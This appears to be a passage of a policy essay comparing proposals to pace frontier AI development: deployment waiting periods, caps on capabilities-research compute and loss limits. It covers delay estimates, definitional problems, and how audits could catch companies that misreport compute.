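Anthropic won't apply the new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Designing a training run clearly counts, but speeding up the software that every experiment runs on may not. Much safety research also makes models more useful. Because the commitment says "aimed", whether such work is off limits depends on what the researcher intended.

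elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, use a crisper definition, under which a company may use only models above a certain age for AI research. If the age is that of the model's current weights, every update restarts the clock, and nobody has to decide whether an update was significant or when training ended. A drafter could deal with the third gap by listing what a new model may do while it waits, such as undergo tests, and forbidding all other internal use. That would be costly, because the company's safety and security teams would have to work with the older model too. The rule should also cover models from other companies. Otherwise, each developer could use its rival's newest release while its own waited.

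A breach of a two-week waiting period can be over before anyone reports it. An evaluator inside the company could still find it afterwards in the records of who used the new model and for what. However, Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company that wanted to cheat would do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Checking a waiting period therefore requires accounting for all the company's computing power, even though the rule doesn't mention compute.

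### Is two weeks long enough to matter?

Häggström thinks Anthropic's promise is hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI needs six more generations to get beyond anyone's control, and all progress stops during each 14-day wait, the promise would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation for Amodei's proposed law gives 360 to 540 days.

These figures are too high, as Häggström himself suggests, because the previous model keeps working while the new one waits. If research goes 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the previous one, a 14-day wait delays research by only a third of that time, or 4.7 days, and six waits delay it by four weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports similar results from a more detailed model of AI progress.

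| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic had also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thought the estimate was slightly too low. Anthropic had its own reasons for the postponement. The Straits Times reported that the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

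Häggström is right that 14 days will not keep anyone safe. His deeper complaint is that Amodei won't adopt the longer period unless competitors do too, when a company that might destroy the world should take any delay it can get. This is hard to answer as a moral argument, but it doesn't help a drafter who needs several companies to move together. A short wait is useful to that drafter because a company that keeps it alone loses only a few days per model, so it can go first and find out whether the rule works. Anthropic could have got more from the experiment by adding a condition, for example that it would move to 60 days on the date when three named rivals had promised the same. That would have given a rival willing to match 60 days an offer to accept.

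### A cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting what goes into AI research instead of what comes out. A company would first show the public, in four steps, how it uses its computing power. It would then move most of that power away from capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable.

1. The company logs every job on its chips. The log records the chip-hours and, depending on the kind of job, who ran it, on which model, with what code and data, and whether the results feed into training.
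2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit and classifies each job as capabilities work or something else, partly with AI and partly by hand.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

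The proposal gives an example of a company's disclosure before and after a cap.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute would go to paying customers, so a company might lose less from a cap on research compute than the size of the cap suggests. A developer with few customers would lose more, because it has little else to do with its chips, so it would have a reason to hold out for a different rule.

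In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, their term for runaway self-improvement, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to build something more durable. A cap on research's share also allows more research compute as the company grows. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 percent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4, but if the company's total compute triples every year, research compute returns to its old level in 16 months.

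### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition of this". Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, say that restricting the activities a definition covers should slow AI progress substantially, even when companies relabel their work to avoid the restrictions. They add that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

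They note that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, would meet all three conditions. They prefer to make exceptions because a company could then use the rest of its compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. But they keep the simple definition as the default because wrongly counting harmless work is better than missing capabilities work. If the exceptions for narrow safety work and product development prove hard to judge, the parties can drop them.

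This is good drafting because a company has to show that a project belongs on the permitted side. The cap also has an advantage over a capability threshold, where one disputed judgement can decide the whole case. Westover and Sheffield point out that small projects hardly matter. If two auditors disagree about projects that use 2 percent of a company's compute, their totals differ by at most two percentage points.

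The number itself is not very salient, because nothing makes 15 percent stand out from 14 or 20. Dean and Larsen use both 15 and 20. A company that found 15 percent painful could ask for 17. "No more than half" would be a more obvious place to stop, but it would bring the company in the example down only from 66 to 50 percent.

### Auditing the cap

Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat. The attacks that worry them most include using computing power that isn't on the company's own books and labelling capabilities research as something else. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure.

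If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a developer that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows. To be confident that nobody exceeds 15 percent, the parties would have to limit reported use to 9 percent. An error of that size would matter much less for a cap of 50 percent.

Outsiders can use the published sample of projects to run their own check. If a tenth of the compute in the permitted research category is really capabilities work, a random sample of 30 projects includes at least one capabilities project with probability 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 percent. If the share is 2 percent, the probability is 45 percent. Both figures assume readers can recognise a capabilities project from its description. Dean and Larsen also want the company to publish its figures where lying has consequences, first in the safety framework that California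 requires and later in its financial reports.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, including how a company allocates its compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. But Anthropic had dropped METR's planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities, so rivals would have to trust Anthropic's own account of that division.

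A regulator might get much of the benefit by setting a minimum share of compute for safety research instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving compute from customers to safety research lowers it to 51 percent, and if the risk is 25 percent, the same move lowers it to 14 percent. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. However, the model sets a deadline for every gain in capability, which rules out the long delays that Larsen and Dean want. A regulator setting a minimum share would also have to draw the same disputed line between safety and capabilities research.

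### The three designs side by side

Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps, puts waiting periods second, and thinks any limit on the models themselves is a bad way to pace AI. elifland and romeo rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long run. The two rules would share most of their inspection costs, since both require accounting for every chip.

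The delay estimates in the table come from different models and are not strictly comparable. The AI Futures Project, which favours caps, produced the estimates for both waiting periods and caps.

| | Limit on loss | Waiting period | Cap on research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Salience** | Low until developers share a unit and a test text | High, but 14, 60 and 90 days compete | Low, since 15 percent is no more obvious than 20 |
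| **Discreteness** | High for the number, low for the milestone that lifts it | High if it depends on the model's age, low if it depends on the purpose of the work | Low for a single project, better for the total |
| **Verifiability** | Low unless a neutral body tests the raw model | Moderate, with usage records and an account of all chips | Moderate, with an audit and an error of about 6 percent |
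| **Effect on progress** | At best, about half the speed (Ivanov) | About 2 weeks' delay to automated AI research for a 14-day wait, or 2 months for 60 to 90 days (Lifland) | About a year's delay to an intelligence explosion for a 15 percent cap (Larsen and Dean) |
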